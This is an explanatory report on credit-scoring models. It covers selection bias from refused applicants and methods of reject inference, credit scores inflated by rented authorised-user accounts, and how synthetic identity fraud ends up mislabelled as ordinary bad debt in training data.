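In the earlier worked example, the half of applicants with an old account defaulted at a rate of 5 percent and the other half at 20 percent. Lending was profitable only when the default rate was below about 11.8 percent. Suppose 1,000 similar people apply every year, and the lender accepts all of them in the first year. It records 125 defaults, calculates the default rate for each group, and refuses everyone without an old account in the second year. Of the 500 loans it makes that year, 25 default. Of the 100 borrowers that year who had recently paid other bills late, 15 defaulted, so the lender also refuses late payers in the third year.

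| Year | Loans | Defaults in the new data | Default rate | Applicants with no outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 125 | 12.5% | 0 |
| 2 | 500 | 25 | 5% | 500 |
| 3 | 400 | 10 | 2.5% | 600 |

The lender was right to refuse both groups. But suppose the builder fits the next model only to the third year's loans. Those borrowers all have an old account and no late bills, so the regression cannot estimate a weight for either feature. If the builder drops both features, the model predicts a default rate of about 2.5 percent for everyone, the lender accepts all 1,000 applicants, and 125 default again. Keeping older loans in the data prevents this, but those loans go out of date, and the lender makes no new loans to the refused groups to replace them.

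Lenders can lack outcomes for most of the applications they receive. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 data from LendingClub, a US lending platform, in which 53,367 loans have known outcomes and 337,277 refused applications have none.

Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) simulated the process over 500 rounds in *Fighting Sampling Bias*. In each round, 100 invented people applied, of whom 70 would default, and the lender accepted 15. It chose the first 15 by the single most informative feature, as a new lender might rely on a credit bureau's score. In each later round, it fitted a model to the outcomes of all its earlier loans and accepted the 15 applicants with the lowest predicted risk. On one feature, no accepted applicant had a value between −3 and 1, although the most common value among all applicants was in that range.

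When the lender tested its model on people it had accepted, only about 1.4 percent of those with the best scores turned out bad. In a representative sample of applicants, about 21 percent did. Some of these bad outcomes were unavoidable, because good and bad applicants overlapped. A model trained on all applicants' outcomes, including those of refused applicants, had a bad rate about 6 points lower. Ignoring refused applicants therefore had a larger effect on the lender's estimate of its bad rate, which was about 20 points too low, than on the bad rate itself.

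### Monedo's unscored loans

The same study used real data on small consumer loans that Monedo offered in Spain between 2013 and 2019. The data contained 2,409 features, including stated income, bank transactions and the time an applicant took to fill in the form. A loan counted as bad if the borrower was behind on payments for at least three months in a row.

| Group | Applications | Bad loans |
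|---|---|---|
| Accepted after scoring | 39,579 | 39% |
| Refused after scoring | 18,047 | unknown |
| Accepted at random, without scoring | 1,967 | 66% |

The randomly accepted group represents everyone who applied, including people whom Monedo would have accepted anyway, so the refused applicants must have been riskier still. Monedo historically accepted 20 to 40 percent of applicants. If 39 percent of those went bad, then between 73 and 84 percent of the others would have to go bad to produce an overall rate of 66 percent. (The table implies a much higher acceptance rate, so the data probably leave out many refusals.)

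The researchers trained a model on the accepted applicants alone and tested it on the random sample. It still separated good applicants from bad ones fairly well. Among the 20 to 40 percent of applicants with the lowest predicted risk, 23.9 percent went bad, compared with 66 percent in the whole sample. The model's AUC was 0.798, meaning it had a 79.8 percent chance of giving a randomly chosen bad applicant a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

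A lender without the random sample would not have known these figures. Estimates based on accepted applicants were too optimistic, with a typical error of 0.123 in the AUC and 3.6 points in the bad rate. They were also a poor guide for choosing a model. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues, 2019) compared many versions of a model on accepted applicants and on an unbiased sample. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.0132, so picking the version that did best on accepted applicants would have been little better than picking one at random.

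The Monedo data cannot show the full loss from training only on accepted applicants, because nobody knows whether the 18,047 refused applicants would have repaid. The estimate of 6 points comes only from the simulation.

### Testing a model on refused applicants too

To get a better estimate without making random loans, Kozodoi and his co-authors put refused applicants back into the test and treated their outcomes as uncertain. Their method, which they call Bayesian evaluation, works as follows:

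1. The lender assembles a test set of accepted and refused applicants from the same period, in the proportions in which it accepted and refused them.
2. It gives each refused applicant a probability of being bad, using the score from the original decision or from its current model.
3. It draws a random label for each refused applicant with that probability. Someone with a probability of 70 percent gets the label "bad" in about 70 percent of draws.
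4. It calculates the new model's AUC, bad rate or any other measure on the whole test set.
5. It repeats the draw and averages the results until the average stops changing.

On Monedo's data, this cut the typical error in the AUC from 0.123 to 0.011 and the error in the bad rate from 3.6 points to 1.3, measured against the true values from the random sample. In the simulation, the error in the bad rate fell by more than half but was still about 9 points.

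The probabilities in step 2 usually come from a model that the lender fitted to accepted applicants. If that model wrongly rates some group of refused applicants as safe, the test will repeat the mistake. The method still did better than ignoring refused applicants when the researchers added a lot of noise to the probabilities, but random noise is a milder problem than a consistent error about one kind of applicant.

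### Guessing labels for training

The crudest form of *reject inference* labels all refused applicants as bad and adds them to the training data. Other versions label each refused applicant according to the existing model's score, or train only on accepted applicants and give more weight to those who resemble refused ones. The Heckman model estimates the acceptance decision and the default together, and allows unrecorded facts to influence both.

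The 2024 paper proposed a more selective method, *bias-aware self-learning*:

1. **Filter.** The lender fits an isolation forest to its accepted applicants. This algorithm measures how easily random splits of the data separate one case from the rest. The lender then discards the refused applicants who differ most from accepted ones, and can also discard those who resemble them most. The best setting for Monedo discarded only the most unusual 1 percent.
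2. **Label.** The lender takes a random share of the remaining refused applicants, 30 percent in Monedo's case, and scores them with a logistic regression fitted to accepted applicants. It labels the safest 1 percent as good and the riskiest 2 percent as bad, and leaves the others without a label.
3. **Train.** It adds the newly labelled applicants to the training data and fits the model it will actually use, which combines many small decision trees.
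4. **Check.** It tests that model with Bayesian evaluation. If the result has improved, it returns to step 2 with the same score cutoffs, for at most five rounds, and finally keeps the best model.

The method uses logistic regression for labelling because its probabilities match real frequencies more closely. A regression can also extrapolate to feature values outside the range found among accepted applicants, which decision trees cannot do.

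The first pass labels fewer than 1 percent of the refused applicants. In the simulation, labelling all of them made the training data match the applicant population almost exactly, but so many of the extra guesses were wrong that the resulting models were worse than those from labelling a carefully chosen 3 to 9 percent. Bias-aware self-learning removed only about 4 percent of the measured difference between the training data and the population, but recovered about a quarter of the 6 points lost in training.

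These are the results on Monedo's random sample:

| Treatment of refused applicants | AUC | Bad rate at 20–40% acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Label them all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label them by a score cutoff | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Heckman model (two-step version) | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Reweight the accepted applicants | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

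The new method prevents about 18 bad loans in every 1,000, compared with ignoring refused applicants. In the simulations it helped only when the lender accepted fewer than about 20 percent of applicants, a limit that depended on assuming 30 percent of applicants were good. It also performed worse than the Heckman model once staff overrode more than about a fifth of the model's decisions for reasons missing from the data. That finding matters for lenders that rely on soft information, but Monedo's approvals were fully automated.

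To estimate the effect on profit, the researchers simulated loans averaging $375 at 17.33 percent interest, based on US market statistics. If the lender loses half of what a bad borrower owes, bias-aware self-learning adds $2.97 per loan. Bayesian evaluation adds $29.27 when the lender uses it to decide what share of applicants to accept. The larger figure needs caution because the paper reports it inconsistently. The paper calls it an eight percent improvement in profit, but $29.27 is about 8 percent of the amount lent, and the stated maximum gain of 5.67 cents per dollar lent would be about $21 on a $375 loan. Even $21 is several times the gain from self-learning, and the researchers conclude that lenders can gain much more from better evaluation than from guessing the labels of rejected applicants.

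### Why reject inference has disappointed

Earlier, Mancisidor, Kampffmeyer and colleagues (2019) had reviewed the literature in *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* and reported that no empirical study of reweighting had found a significant improvement in either bias correction or model performance. Several of those studies used data that included outcomes for refused applicants (one dataset had 8,168 accepted and 4,040 refused applicants), so a lack of suitable test data does not fully explain the poor results.

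One possible reason is that reweighting uses accepted applicants to represent similar people who were refused. If a lender refuses 80 percent of people with certain features, each person it accepts from that group counts 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 times. If it refuses all of them, the group has no accepted applicants to reweight. Reweighting also assumes that accepted and refused people with the same recorded features default at the same rate. This assumption fails when loan officers act on soft information that the data doesn't record. Kozodoi and colleagues tried ten versions of reweighting on Monedo's data, and only four produced a lower bad rate than ignoring refused applicants. The table above shows the best of the ten.

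In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) re-examined a study he had co-written about a German bank. The bank had received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. The study had tried to correct for refusals that depended on the applicant's likely outcome. This correction needs a "shadow variable", a feature that predicts default but has no separate influence on the bank's decision. The study had used the number of months at the current address, which Bücker found met the second condition but barely predicted default. Of the 13 features, only the credit bureau score predicted default strongly enough, but it also influenced acceptance.

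This conflict is hard to avoid, because a lender that finds a good predictor of default will use it to make decisions. Bücker found no usable shadow variable in LendingClub's 2014 data either, despite its 1.8 million applications. He concludes that such data do not contain the information needed to determine the correction.

Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, limit the guessing by labelling only the refused applicants who are closest to the accepted ones. A related paper from the same project, *Balancing Performance and Inclusion*, reports a trade-off between ordinary accuracy and measures designed for reject inference. Labelling only the closest applicants reduces wrong labels, but it adds no information about the people who differ most from past borrowers.

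Some lenders' checks on refused applicants are circular. *AI-BAAM* (2025), which describes a credit score for small businesses in Malaysia, scores refused applicants with the existing model, finds none in the low-risk category, and takes this as evidence that the refusals reflected real risk. But the model was trained on approved applicants, so its scores cannot confirm how the refused ones would have behaved.

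### From missing outcomes to an exploitable fault

Any claim that these gaps were exploitable is an inference, because Kozodoi and colleagues did not test the model against an adversary. The applicants in Monedo's random sample were much riskier than its accepted borrowers, but this does not show that anyone had found a profile the model scored wrongly, or could easily match one. The labels also did not separate fraud from inability to pay.

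A gap in the outcome data becomes exploitable when a new model extrapolates from accepted borrowers and gives a low risk score to a combination of features that the lender had always refused. While the lender refuses everyone with that combination, an attacker gains nothing by copying it. Once the new model accepts it, an attacker who finds it can borrow until the defaults enter the training data and the lender retrains the model. If a model wrongly refuses a group, the lender gets no repayment data to correct the mistake, so it can last indefinitely.

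*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) combines strategic behaviour and missing labels in one mathematical framework. The lender publishes a model, the population responds to it, and the lender observes outcomes only for people whose scores pass the threshold. The framework describes how the two problems could interact, but measuring how often they do would require a test on real applicants.

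### What random acceptance costs

Accepting applicants at random lets a lender observe outcomes it would otherwise have to guess, but the lender pays for the defaults. Under the assumptions in the profit simulation, a good loan of $375 earns about $65 and a bad one loses about $155. Since 66 percent of the random loans were bad, they lose about $80 each on average, or roughly $158,000 for all 1,967. These figures are only illustrative, because Monedo's ordinary loans would also have lost money on the same assumptions. Its real terms were probably more favourable.

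A lender can reduce the cost by accepting only a small share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) tested this on three real datasets and found that accepting 2 to 5 percent of them was enough to diagnose how badly a model's decisions were distorting its data, at almost no cost. Accepting some of these applicants improved a measure of how well the lender chose whom to refuse. But accuracy was highest when the lender accepted none, so a lender that judged the experiment by accuracy would have stopped it.

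The cost would be higher for a lender like Monedo. Two to five percent of its 18,047 refused applicants is about 360 to 900 people. Since they were riskier than the average applicant, the lender would lose more than $80 per loan on the assumptions above, or at least $29,000 to $72,000 in total.

Random acceptance is also better at finding common gaps than rare ones. If one applicant in 1,000 belonged to a particular fraud scheme, a sample of 1,967 would contain about two of them on average, and none about one time in seven. It would miss any scheme that began after the trial.

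### What US supervisors expect of development data

US model-risk guidance does not require banks to collect outcomes for applicants they would refuse. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency replaced SR 11-7, their main guidance on models, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says that testing during development may include critically assessing the data's quality and relevance. It also says that validation should cover how the builder selected the data, and that later monitoring should consider whether changes in clients or products have made the data less relevant. When a bank buys a model, sound practice includes understanding the data the vendor used to develop it.

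These are principles rather than enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers ordinary statistical models and most machine learning, but excludes generative and agentic AI.

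The guidance also recommends comparing a model's output with real outcomes. A lender that never accepts anyone its model would refuse can observe those outcomes only for people the model approved.

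## Rented credit histories in US credit scores

In the worked example with 1,000 applicants, some people got loans by renting an old account. US consumers can do this in practice. From 2007, firms sold them places on strangers' credit card accounts, and the account's full history then appeared on the buyer's credit file. Economists at the Federal Reserve have estimated how much such a place could raise a score. They have also measured how much accounts of this kind help a model predict default, which is the reason for counting them.

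### How someone else's account enters a credit file

An *authorised user* may spend on another person's credit card account but has no legal duty to repay the debt. Parents often add their children as authorised users to help them learn to manage credit and build a credit history.

US credit scores came to count authorised-user accounts because of a rule against discrimination. In the 1970s, women complained to the Federal Reserve that they could not get credit because lenders had reported joint accounts only in their husbands' names. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) describes how Regulation B addressed this. Since 1975, a lender that reports an account to the credit bureaus has had to report it for a spouse who is an authorised user as well as for the account holder. When that spouse applies for credit, the new lender must consider the account's history if it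 is available. The Federal Reserve reasoned that the spouse had often contributed as much to the payment record as the person who owed the money.

The rule covers only spouses, but lenders generally report every authorised user and do not mark which ones are married to the account holder. A scoring firm therefore cannot count only the spouses. The FICO score traditionally gave an authorised-user account the same weight as a person's own account.

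The bureaus also add the account's whole history to the user's file, no matter when the user joined. If someone joins a 20-year-old account today, 20 years of payments will appear on their file as soon as the lender reports the change.

### The trade in places on old accounts

"Piggybacking" means using another person's account only to improve one's own record. A buyer paid an intermediary between $1,000 and $2,000, and the account holder could earn about $200 a month. The buyer received neither a card nor the account number. The intermediaries looked for accounts between two years and several decades old, often with credit limits above $50,000. The account holder took a risk, because a buyer who got a card directly from the bank could legally run up charges on it.

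The trade in rented credit histories made one feature of the scoring formula easier to manipulate, although the formula had not changed. People with no relative to share an old account could now pay a fee instead of waiting years for their own account to age.

Avery and colleagues did not try to count the buyers, whom they describe as difficult if not impossible to identify from bureau records. The rating agency Fitch had found authorised-user accounts on the files of people with high FICO scores who defaulted on their mortgages. This is weak evidence of buying, since more than a third of all people with a scoreable file had at least one such account. Rajan and colleagues had also considered whether inflated scores explained the errors of subprime default models, and found that the pattern of errors did not fit. Some buyers may not be real people, because fraudsters can use the same accounts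 to give an invented identity a credit history.

### What existing accounts add, and what one good account could add

The Federal Reserve economists used a nationally representative sample of credit records from TransUnion, one of the three national credit bureaus. The records dated from June 2003, with an update from December 2004. The economists scored the 232,467 records that had enough recent activity, using the model the Federal Reserve had built for its report to Congress.

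That model has three scorecards, each with its own features and points. One is for people with two or fewer accounts, and another is for people with more accounts and a serious blemish, such as a bankruptcy or a payment 90 days late. The third is for everyone else. The model converts the result to a percentile from 0 to 100, so a quarter of people have a score of 25 or less. One point on this percentile scale equals roughly five points on the FICO scale.

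In the first test, the economists deleted the authorised-user accounts from the files of the 81,346 people who had any, then scored the files again. The accounts had raised scores by an average of 0.49 points, or about two and a half FICO points. The median effect was zero. For 68 percent of these people, the accounts changed the score by no more than 2.5 points in either direction.

The second test added one excellent authorised-user account to each of the 232,467 files. The account had been open since March 1987, with a limit of $15,000, a balance of $1 and no late payments. Only a tenth of accounts were older, and a tenth had a higher limit. Adding the account raised scores by 6.9 points on average, equivalent to about 35 FICO points.

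The table compares the two tests. "Own accounts" are accounts a person holds alone or jointly. The last column gives the share of subprime borrowers the added account would move into a better category.

| Group | Average effect of existing authorised-user accounts | Score before adding an account | Average effect of adding one | Subprime borrowers who move up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | +0.5 | 50.0 | +6.9 | 28% |
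| Two or fewer own accounts | +4.8 | 44.6 | +19.4 | 50% |
| Oldest own account under two years old | +5.1 | 37.9 | +22.4 | 43% |
| More than ten own accounts | −0.2 | 53.7 | +3.5 | 19% |
| Two or more late payments in the past two years | −0.1 | 11.3 | +5.8 | 8% |

Scores for people with thin files rose from 44.6 to 64.0, equivalent to a gain of nearly 100 FICO points. Of the 56,000 subprime borrowers in the sample, 27.2 percent became near-prime and 0.7 percent became prime. About a third of near-prime borrowers became prime.

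The added account helped people with recent late payments much less. They gained almost six points on average, but most started so far below the near-prime boundary of about 24 that they stayed subprime. About 1 percent of all people lost points, mainly because an additional account could move someone with a thin file and an old blemish onto the scorecard for people with blemishes, where the same record received a lower score.

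The economists chose the account to give a reasonable upper bound. An account that someone actually rents might add less to the buyer's score, and the score may fall if the account's holder later misses a payment.

### Why an average effect of half a point hid the fault

Write S(x) for the credit score of a person with record x, where a high score means a safe borrower. Let x⁻ be the same record without its authorised-user accounts. The first test measured the average of

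S(x) − S(x⁻)

over people who already had such accounts. A prospective buyer cares about something else. If T is the lowest score that a lender will accept, the buyer needs an account a, from among those on sale, for which

S(x) < T ≤ S(x + a).

The average depends on who has authorised-user accounts and which ones they have. Of the 81,346 people in the first test, 72 percent had more than ten accounts of their own, so one or two more made little difference. Only 4 percent had thin files. People with thin files are much more common in the general population, and they have the most to gain.

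Most of these people also hadn't picked the accounts for their effect on a score. Those whose own oldest account was under two years old were authorised users on accounts that averaged four years, whereas the account in the second test was 16 years old. Some people had joined accounts in poor condition, so their losses cancelled out other people's gains. The accounts raised the scores of 7.3 percent of users by more than 7.5 points and lowered the scores of 5.5 percent by more than 7.5 points.

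The two averages also cover different groups. Averaged over all 232,467 people, including those with no authorised-user accounts, the 0.49-point effect falls to 0.17, about a fortieth of the effect of the ideal account. A model builder who ranked features by average effect would probably place this one near the bottom. A more useful check is to add the best account on sale to each refused applicant's file and count how many would then pass.

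### What the model loses without the accounts

The economists next refitted all three scorecards without authorised-user data. They tested both versions of each scorecard on accounts opened between July and December 2003, excluding those on which the person was only an authorised user.

When authorised-user accounts were excluded from the score, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic, which measures how well a score separates good accounts from bad ones, fell from 57.1 to 57.0 overall and from 42.7 to 40.2 for people with thin files. Authorised-user accounts are most informative for people with little else on file, who can also gain the most by buying a place on one.

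Marriage may explain part of their value. Without the accounts, the KS statistic fell from 61.0 to 59.8 for married people but rose from 52.9 to 53.9 for single people. This would make sense if spouses share money and manage their debts together, so that one spouse's record is informative about the other. Differences of this size should be treated with caution, though, because dropping the data also raised the statistic by 2 points among people with three to five accounts of their own, for no obvious reason.

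The loss might also be smaller in practice. The economists only recalculated the original features, whereas a firm building a new score could choose new ones to replace the lost information.

These results use records from 2003, before the firms in this trade appeared in 2007, so almost all the authorised users on file had joined a relative's or friend's card for ordinary reasons. If many buyers entered the data, an authorised-user account would predict repayment less well.

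### VantageScore's exclusion and FICO's filter

VantageScore ignored authorised-user accounts. In a statement carried by insideARM, a debt-collection trade news site, the credit bureau Equifax said buyers had never been able to manipulate VantageScore or its own Risk Score 3.0 in this way. It argued that being an authorised user does not show an ability to pay. Equifax had an interest in promoting both scores, but the claim follows from their design, because an account that a formula ignores cannot raise the score.

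Even with the exclusion, the law requires lenders to consider a spouse's shared accounts when their history is available. FICO used this as a selling point when it announced a filter for a new version, FICO 08. It said its score had helped lenders comply since 1989 by counting authorised-user accounts automatically.

FICO had apparently planned to drop the accounts from that version too, but the evidence is thin. A moderator on the company's consumer forum recalled, in a thread called *FICO 04 / FICO 8 and AU Scoring*, that FICO backed away from the plan during development. FICO announced that new technology would reduce the effect of deliberate tampering while spouses and "other genuine authorized users" kept the benefit of their shared accounts.

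Such a filter is difficult to design because the credit file does not show which authorized users are spouses and which have paid a stranger. The filter would have to infer this from other features, and sellers could then look for accounts that pass. According to myFICO's *How do authorized user accounts impact the FICO Score?*, FICO releases only the score and a few codes with it, partly to prevent reverse engineering. But a seller can still learn a good deal about the formula by watching how buyers' scores change.

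According to the same page, recent versions give authorised-user accounts less weight than a person's own accounts, while older versions treat the two alike. The remedy therefore protects only lenders that use a recent version. Even for those lenders, the lower weight reduces what a buyer gains from a place on an account but does not eliminate it.

A lender could instead keep the feature and demand a higher score. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models applicants who can either manipulate a feature or genuinely improve, with uncertain results either way. In this model, a firm that anticipates these choices sets a stricter threshold, which encourages more people to improve. This assumes that manipulation is easier but improvement is more effective. For someone with a thin file, a rented account may be both easier and more effective, since no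 honest effort can produce 16 years of history in a month. The paper excludes such cases because one action is better on both counts. In those cases, a stricter threshold would mostly keep out people who do not cheat.

### Young adults on their families' cards

Researchers at Rice University and the University of Wisconsin-Madison have since used 16 years of credit data to examine how people with borrowed histories repay. Money (2026), a personal-finance site, reported their findings in February. Young adults who were authorised users on relatives' cards had credit scores about 30 points higher than others of their age, despite having no credit activity of their own. The advantage ranged from 22 to 42 points, depending on how long they had been authorised users. About 16 percent of 21-year-olds were authorised users, nearly twice the share in 2010.

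With their higher scores, authorised users were 2.7 percentage points more likely to be approved for a car loan and 2.9 points more likely to get a mortgage. But they were 0.5 to 0.8 points more likely to fall at least 90 days behind on a debt than people who started with the same score but had no such help. For those with long borrowed histories, the difference was 1.7 to 1.9 points. Their scores fell after a few years to a level that better reflected their risk, but many already had the loan by then.

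Comparing default rates among people with equal scores directly tests a proxy feature. If a borrowed history were as informative as a person's own, the two groups would default equally often. Their default rates differed, and the gap was widest where the borrowed history was longest. Determining whether all or only some of the 30 points were unearned would also require the overall rate of serious delinquency in this age group.

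This result is compatible with the Federal Reserve economists' finding that authorised-user accounts improve prediction, particularly for thin files. A 22-year-old on a parent's card may be less likely to default than another 22-year-old with nothing on file, so the account helps a model to rank them. The model can still add more points than the difference in risk justifies. Giving these accounts their own, smaller weight could correct this for families, but any weight above zero would still let people raise their scores by paying to be added to an account.

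Nearly all the people in this study were relatives of the account holder and had not bought their places on the account. Unlike a stranger who rents out a place, a parent who shares a card may also teach a child to manage money and help with a missed payment. Buyers also have no reason to pay for a place unless their own record would not get them the loan they want. Their extra risk is therefore probably larger than the children's, but the study does not measure it.

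The researchers also roughly estimated how much money the higher score would save a borrower. A 30-point advantage would save about $13,265 in interest on a 30-year mortgage of $350,000, and about $340 on a five-year car loan of $25,000. Buyers paid $1,000 to $2,000 for a rented account around 2007, so renting one before taking out a mortgage could save far more than it cost. For the car loan, it would cost more than it saved, unless the lender would otherwise have refused the loan.

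### Keeping the features that applicants cannot change

A scoring firm could drop every feature that does not itself affect repayment. In theory, this stops applicants from gaming the score through features that predict repayment without affecting it, but it also discards much useful information. Kühne and colleagues analyse a less drastic option, the *stable blanket*, which keeps the causes of repayment and other informative features that applicants cannot manipulate.

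To find it, the builder needs a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each cause to its effects. The steps are as follows:

1. Mark every feature that applicants can change directly.
2. Remove each marked feature that is an effect of the outcome, and everything that this feature affects in turn.
3. From what remains, keep the smallest set of features that contains all the available information about the outcome.

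Causes stay in the set even if applicants can change them, because changing a cause also changes the outcome.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that the outcome is whether someone handles debt reliably. A steady income is one cause of reliability. A good payment record and a place on a relative's credit card are effects of it, because reliable people pay their own accounts on time and relatives are more willing to add them to a card. The bank reports the payment record, and a person can improve it only by paying, but they can buy a place on a card from a stranger. The stable blanket therefore includes the income and the payment record but excludes the place on the card.

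The second step matters a lot for credit files because a single added account can change many features at once, including the age of the oldest account, the number of accounts and the overall utilisation. The builder has to recalculate all of these from the person's own accounts, as the Federal Reserve economists did when they refitted their model. The age of the oldest account can then stay in the score, since a person can't make their own account older except by waiting.

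If lenders marked which authorised users were spouses, a scoring firm could treat those accounts separately. Faking a marriage in a bank's records would be harder than buying a place on a card. The firm might then keep much of the information that spouses' shared accounts seem to provide.

The underlying idea is *invariance*. A set of features is invariant if the chance of each outcome, given those features, stays the same whatever applicants do to the features they control. The causes of the outcome form one such set. Kühne and colleagues prove that, for two common kinds of applicant objective, a predictor based on the stable blanket does at least as well as one based on the causes alone. The builder does not need to know what each change costs. This is an advantage over methods that need a cost function, because a lender may not know what a place on a stranger's card will cost next year.

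But the builder needs to know which features applicants can change. A list drawn up in 2003 might well have omitted the age of the oldest account, because nobody was selling it yet. The builder also needs either the causal graph or data from several settings in which the features behaved differently. The proofs concern ideal predictors, and they don't cover a fitted model that has to extrapolate because applicants have moved their features outside the range of its training data.

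### Whether a higher score can itself reduce default

As defined earlier, a fault is exploitable only if the person's true chance of a bad outcome stays the same after the change. Renting an account doesn't change the buyer's income or debts, but it may still lower that chance, because a higher score can lead to cheaper loans, which are easier to repay.

Some evidence suggests that early scores have lasting effects. Bach, Campa and colleagues (2023) found in *Born to Be (Sub)Prime* that credit histories inherited from parents raised young people's first scores, which tended to persist. The inherited histories affected later borrowing, such as whether a person had a mortgage, only through the first score.

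Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, measured how credit scores affect default. A score falls when a lender checks the report of someone applying for credit, but the formula counts several of these checks, called inquiries, as one if they fall within 14 days. Two people with almost identical reports can therefore have different scores because one made a second application just inside the 14 days and the other just outside. The study compared people on either side of this cutoff to separate the effect of the score from the effect of the borrower's circumstances.

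An additional counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. The default rate did not change among people with clean records, but it rose by 3.2 percentage points over two years among those with earlier derogatory entries, which are serious negative items on a credit report. For this second group, the researchers estimate that at least 13 percent of the relationship between scores and default is self-fulfilling.

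If a lower score pushes people with poor records towards default, the higher score from a rented account might keep some of them from defaulting. But the study measured the effect of a small fall, not of a rise of 35 points or more, and a higher score can also lead someone to take on a bigger debt. The people who seem most likely to benefit are also among those a rented account helps least to qualify for credit. In the simulation, only 8 percent of subprime borrowers with two or more recent late payments moved up a category. Buyers with thin but clean files gain far more points, but Duarte and Fonseca found no effect on default for people with clean records.

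The Rice and Wisconsin findings come from comparing authorised users with other people who had the same score, so they do not show how those users would have repaid with a lower score. A borrowed history could reduce a young person's risk and still leave it higher than the new score implies.

Even if cheaper credit reduces defaults, the reduction may be too small to make the loans profitable. In the worked example, 20 percent of the renters defaulted, and loans were profitable only if the default rate was below 11.8 percent. Cheaper credit would have to prevent about two fifths of the renters' defaults before the lender stopped losing money on them.

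In the stable blanket framework, applicants can influence the outcome by changing its causes, but the score itself has no effect on it. That assumption fails if lenders charge more to people with low scores and the higher payments cause some of them to default. Changing the scoring formula then changes who defaults, so the relation between the features and default is no longer fixed, even for features that applicants cannot change.

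Duarte and Fonseca show that a scoring firm's incentives depend on how it judges a score. A firm that wants accurate forecasts would try to limit self-fulfilling defaults, but one that wants to separate defaulters from non-defaulters would not, because a low score that pushes someone into default makes the two groups easier to tell apart. The KS statistic measures this separation. If some people in the 2003 data defaulted partly because they had no relative's account to raise their score, those defaults would count under this measure as evidence that authorised-user accounts predict risk.

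## Invented identities recorded as ordinary bad debt

In *synthetic identity fraud*, a fraudster invents a borrower from false details and often some real ones, such as a made-up name and a child's Social Security number. The fraudster builds a good credit record in that name, borrows as much as possible and disappears, leaving the lender with no real borrower to pursue for the debt. Lenders often record the loss as ordinary bad debt. Their fraud models are then trained without the case labelled as fraud, and their default models are trained on it as if a real borrower had failed to repay.

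### How a credit file can exist for nobody

The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) distinguishes synthetic identity fraud from traditional identity theft, in which the fraudster pretends to be a particular real person. A synthetic identity may be entirely made up, a slightly altered version of someone's real details, or a mix of real and false ones.

When someone applies for credit, the lender sends an inquiry to a credit bureau. If the bureau has no file for the applicant, it opens one, even if the lender then refuses the application. According to the Federal Reserve's *Mitigating Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2020), the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires this whether or not anyone has validated the applicant's identity. Real borrowers also start without a file, but the next lender may take the new file as evidence that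 the person exists.

Credit bureaus generally assume that the first person to seek credit under a Social Security number is its rightful holder. Fraudsters tend to use the numbers of children, elderly people and homeless people, who are less likely to check their credit records. A child may discover the fraud only after turning 18 and applying for a first loan.

Until June 2011, the first three digits of a Social Security number indicated where the government had issued it, and lenders could compare this with what an applicant told them. The Social Security Administration then began assigning numbers at random, partly to protect the system's integrity. This made invented numbers harder to spot.

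In 2013 US prosecutors charged 18 people over a scheme that had run for ten years. The group had created more than 7,000 identities and obtained more than 25,000 credit cards. Investigators knew of more than $200 million in thefts, or about $8,000 per card, and some industry experts speculated that the true loss was close to $1 billion.

### How the fraud label goes missing

Fraud models usually get their labels from customers' disputes, but a synthetic identity has no real cardholder to complain, and the Social Security number may belong to a young child. The lender often discovers the fraud only when its collections staff cannot find anyone to pay the debt, and it may decide that investigating further would cost too much. The Federal Reserve's *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) reports that lenders often misclassify these losses as credit losses.

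A fraudster may spend months or years making small purchases and paying for them on time before causing a loss. If the outcome window closes during that period, the account enters the default model's training data as a good one. The Federal Reserve cites a figure from the credit bureau TransUnion that lenders charge off (write off as unpaid) fewer than 30 percent of likely synthetic accounts. The rest look like ordinary customers.

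Suppose a lender opens 1,000 card accounts, 20 of them under synthetic identities, and 5 percent of the real customers and 30 percent of the synthetic ones default within the outcome window.

| Account holders | Labelled "repaid" | Labelled "defaulted" | Labelled "fraud" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 980 real people | 931 | 49 | 0 |
| 20 synthetic identities | 14 | 6 | 0 |

The fraud model has no examples to learn from. The default model has 20 examples, but 14 of them train it to treat such accounts as safe. Granting credit to some applicants at random, as Monedo did, would not solve this, because the lender would still mislabel the outcomes.

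The 30 percent figure calls for some caution because it covers accounts that TransUnion only suspected of belonging to invented people. Some of the accounts where payments continued may have belonged to real people.

Even when synthetic identities are labeled as defaults, they have little influence on training because they make up a small share of bad loans. Coalesce, an AI company, estimated that they accounted for under 1 percent of loans but slightly more than 20 percent of losses, with each loss averaging 4.6 times a typical credit loss. Those figures imply that only about one in 20 bad loans involves a synthetic identity, or about 77 in a sample of 1,500. Coalesce used data from smaller institutions, so its estimates may not hold for the whole industry.

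A correct record of default can also disappear. In "credit washing", someone falsely claims that identity theft caused a bad debt, and the bureau removes the debt from the file or hides it from scoring models. TransUnion's *The Impersonation Epidemic Drives Costly Fraud Attacks* (2026) reports that debts hidden in this way at consumers' request rose from $923 million at the end of 2024 to $2.2 billion a year later. This total includes claims by genuine victims, so it does not measure fraud. But a successful false claim lets a fraudster reuse the same identity, and a scoring model then receives a file without the default.

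### Why a patient fraudster looks like a good borrower

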